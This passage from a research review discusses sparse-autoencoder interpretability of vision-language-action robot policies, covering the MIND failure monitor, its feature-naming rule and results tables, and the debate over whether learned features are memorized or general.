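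Karmacharya and colleagues then tried to explain the scores in words. They showed GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to describe what the images had in common. GPT-5.5 also judged whether the descriptions of an image's most active features fitted that image. The descriptions fitted ordinary images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers.

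This method can show that the network is misreading an image, but it can't identify what is new. The features come from familiar images, so a photograph of an animal missing from ImageNet can only activate features for animals and textures that are in it. A robot version would have the same limit with an object missing from its demonstrations. It would also need a substitute for the predicted class, because a VLA doesn't predict one. The average feature strengths for each training task might work, with the instruction used to select the task. Karmacharya and colleagues didn't test any robot policies.

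### MIND names its features by a fixed rule

Ahmed and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to VLAs. Their method, MIND, detects failures and is meant to describe them in terms of what the policy was representing at the time. For OpenVLA, they fitted the autoencoder to each token's activations separately at layer 20. It has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at each token.

Researchers often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most and writing down what those inputs have in common. Ahmed and colleagues wanted a naming rule that relied less on judgement, so they fixed a list of concepts before examining any features. Some concepts describe the current state, such as the bowl being in the gripper, and others describe a coming movement, such as closing the gripper. The simulator provides the correct label for every frame.

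A feature gets a concept's name if three conditions hold. The concept must be true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature fires, the feature must fire in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true, and the feature must fire at least 50 times. Suppose the gripper is about to close in 1,000 cases, and a feature fires in 188 of them and 200 cases overall. The two shares are 188/200 = 94% and 188/1,000 = 18.8%, so the feature qualifies. If several concepts qualify, the feature gets the name of the one for which it fires in the largest share of cases.

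The name must then pass the same test on episodes that were not used to choose it. The firings must come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one. On OpenVLA, dozens of features kept their names when tested on starting states that were not used to fit them. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to individual neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of the policy, no name passed.

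They also tested whether the policy acts through these features by holding one at a high value while OpenVLA ran. For 12 of 14 movements, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. On π0.5, the same intervention could push the arm the opposite way. Holding a feature named for +x movement at a high value cut the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. The feature was named for the right axis, but a feature that predicts a movement doesn't necessarily cause it.

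### Splitting the alarm into named parts

For each named feature, MIND's monitor records whether it is active now, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. A logistic model trained on successes and failures combines these numbers z into a score s. The model is linear before its final squashing step, so the difference from the average successful frame splits exactly into one term per number:

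s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ).

Suppose the feature for a grasped bowl is normally active in half of the recent frames but has been active in none of them, and its weight is −4. It contributes −4 × (0 − 0.5) = 2 to the alarm. If the feature for closing the gripper has a weight of 3 and has been active in 60% of recent frames instead of the usual 20%, it contributes 3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.2. The explanation would list the missing grasp first and the repeated closing second.

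In one real case, OpenVLA failed to pick up a black bowl, and the detector raised the alarm 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper supplied 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl activated. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive here. Their inactivity looks more like a general sign of abnormality than an explanation.

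A single inactive feature is weak evidence that its concept is absent. A feature can be named after a concept even if it fires in only 5% of the cases where the concept is true, so a grasp feature may be off during a good grasp. MIND reduces this problem by adding up all the features that share a name.

The table compares this monitor with one that uses the full activation. Both are scored by ROC-AUC on predicting failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

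| Test | Full activation, ROC-AUC | False alarms | Named features, ROC-AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0.988 (0.973–0.999) | 6% | 0.991 (0.980–1.000) | 3% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 2% | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 3% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (0.81–0.98) | 7% | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) | 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (0.84–0.99) | 7% | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) | 5% |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) | 13% | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 13% |
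| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) | 13% | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) | 0% |

Restricting the monitor to named features seems to reduce its accuracy only slightly, if at all. For π0.5 in simulation, the restriction roughly halved the false alarms, but only from about five to about three in 88 successful rollouts. The monitor in that test also used decision trees, to which the exact split into named parts doesn't apply.

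On the real robot, every interval in the table includes 0.5, so the results are compatible with guessing. There were only 19 attempts at the stove task and 22 at the cup task, but Ahmed and colleagues attribute the results more to how the attempts ended. The operator stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt came after the failure began, compared with 64 to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. When they cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts, the median ROC-AUC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. This supports their explanation, although the simulated tasks may also have been easier to monitor.

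### Faithful notes can still be wrong

After an alarm, a small language model turns the record of named features into a short note. Across the three OpenVLA suites, 85 to 89% of its answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched that record, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16, so the language model is probably not the main weakness. On the real stove task, the notes identified the right failure in three of eight cases, often confusing a lid the robot never grasped with one it failed to place. VLA-TuG, which was trained to classify failures directly, did little better than guessing on new real tasks.

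MIND explains failures, not what is unfamiliar about a scene. Its concepts cover the robot, the objects and the coming movement, but not the camera angle, the lighting or the tablecloth. If a moved camera makes the gripper close too early, MIND might identify the early closing but not the camera change. The π0.5 test used displaced and rotated objects, but both successes and failures came from such layouts, so the 0.991 score doesn't measure how well MIND detects unfamiliar layouts. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise sorts features by whether they accompany success or a particular kind of failure.

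A version of the alarm for unfamiliar scenes seems feasible in simulation, where the camera position and lighting are known. One could add these to the list of concepts and train the alarm on familiar and shifted scenes. It would have the same weakness as Zhu and colleagues' seven categories, since it could identify only the changes on its list.

### Are the features general or memorized?

Named features are useful in a new scene only if they keep their meaning there. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most features in π0.5 and OpenVLA are memorized, meaning they respond to a particular episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. A general feature responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes.

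They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two training datasets and fitted a logistic regression to sort the rest. For LIBERO, it computes

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89n + 1.80c + 0.52p − 0.36r).

Here σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, n is how many times the feature activates in an episode where it is active at all, c is the share of episodes where it is active, p is its average peak strength, and r is the fraction of the episode for which it stays active. When the models were fine-tuned on LIBERO, the classifier labeled 97.4% of π0.5's features and 99.6% of OpenVLA's as memorized. π0.5's share was lower, at 89.2%, when it was fine-tuned on DROID data, which covers 1,545 tasks compared with LIBERO's 130. Swann and colleagues consider such comparisons between datasets more reliable than the absolute figures.

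The formula can count a feature as memorized even when it isn't tied to one scene. For example, a feature that activates once in every episode, with a peak of 1 and a duration of a tenth of the episode, gets a probability of 49%, just below a cut-off of 50%. If it activated twice per episode, the probability would be 87%. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features active only at the start or end of many different episodes don't fit their scheme. Other features are only partly tied to one scene, such as one that responded most strongly to someone's chess pieces in a particular office but also, more weakly, to chess boards elsewhere.

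Ahmed and colleagues argue that the conclusion depends on the method. They say that Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame before fitting the autoencoder, and that a person named the features without testing the names on other episodes. When Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate and used a fixed rule, they found many features whose names remained accurate on new starting states and a new task.

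The two studies' proportions of general features are closer than their conclusions suggest. In each OpenVLA suite, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features (less than 0.4%) kept their names when tested from new starting states. Swann and colleagues counted 0.45% of OpenVLA's features as general. MIND's unnamed features aren't necessarily memorized, because they may respond to something missing from the list of concepts. For π0.5, the monitor used far more named features (4,425), but a feature could enter the monitor before its name had passed the test on new episodes. Ahmed and colleagues have therefore shown that useful general features exist, but not that they are typical.

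*Beyond Task Success* (2026) also distinguishes memorized features from general ones, but it divides the general features into those that reflect the current situation and those that help predict what happens next. The predictive features may give earlier warning of failures.

If most features are memorized, a new kitchen should leave many of them silent, and the set of active features would be a sensitive sign of novelty, perhaps too sensitive, since it might also react to a new tablecloth that doesn't affect the task. More dangerously, a feature tied to an old scene may come on in the new one and make the policy repeat the old movement. The active features would then look familiar when the robot was about to go wrong. Repeating old movements would fit Fei and colleagues' finding that policies often went for their usual object when the instruction named another.

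Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that warns the user when a policy relies on a memorized trajectory. They classify nearly all of the features in a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO as memorized, so the monitor might warn constantly unless it were first calibrated to how much reliance is normal in familiar scenes.

If the important features are general, a grasp should activate the same ones in any kitchen. A failure monitor would then be more likely to work in new scenes, but it would be harder to tell from the active features whether a scene was new. Reconstruction error might be a better novelty signal, because it reflects what the familiar features leave out.

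There is little evidence on how the features respond to changed cameras or lighting. Camera distance and lighting varied in Ahmed and colleagues' pot-lifting task for LingBot-VLA, and the features' names still applied on held-out attempts for 37 to 39 of 74 concepts. But the attempts used to fit and name the features came from the same varied task, so the result doesn't show whether the names would apply under a view unlike any of those. Swann and colleagues calculated their statistics on the fine-tuning data. Testing both sets of features on the same LIBERO-Plus scenes would show which ones keep their meaning when the camera moves, and whether those that stop activating do so before the policy fails.
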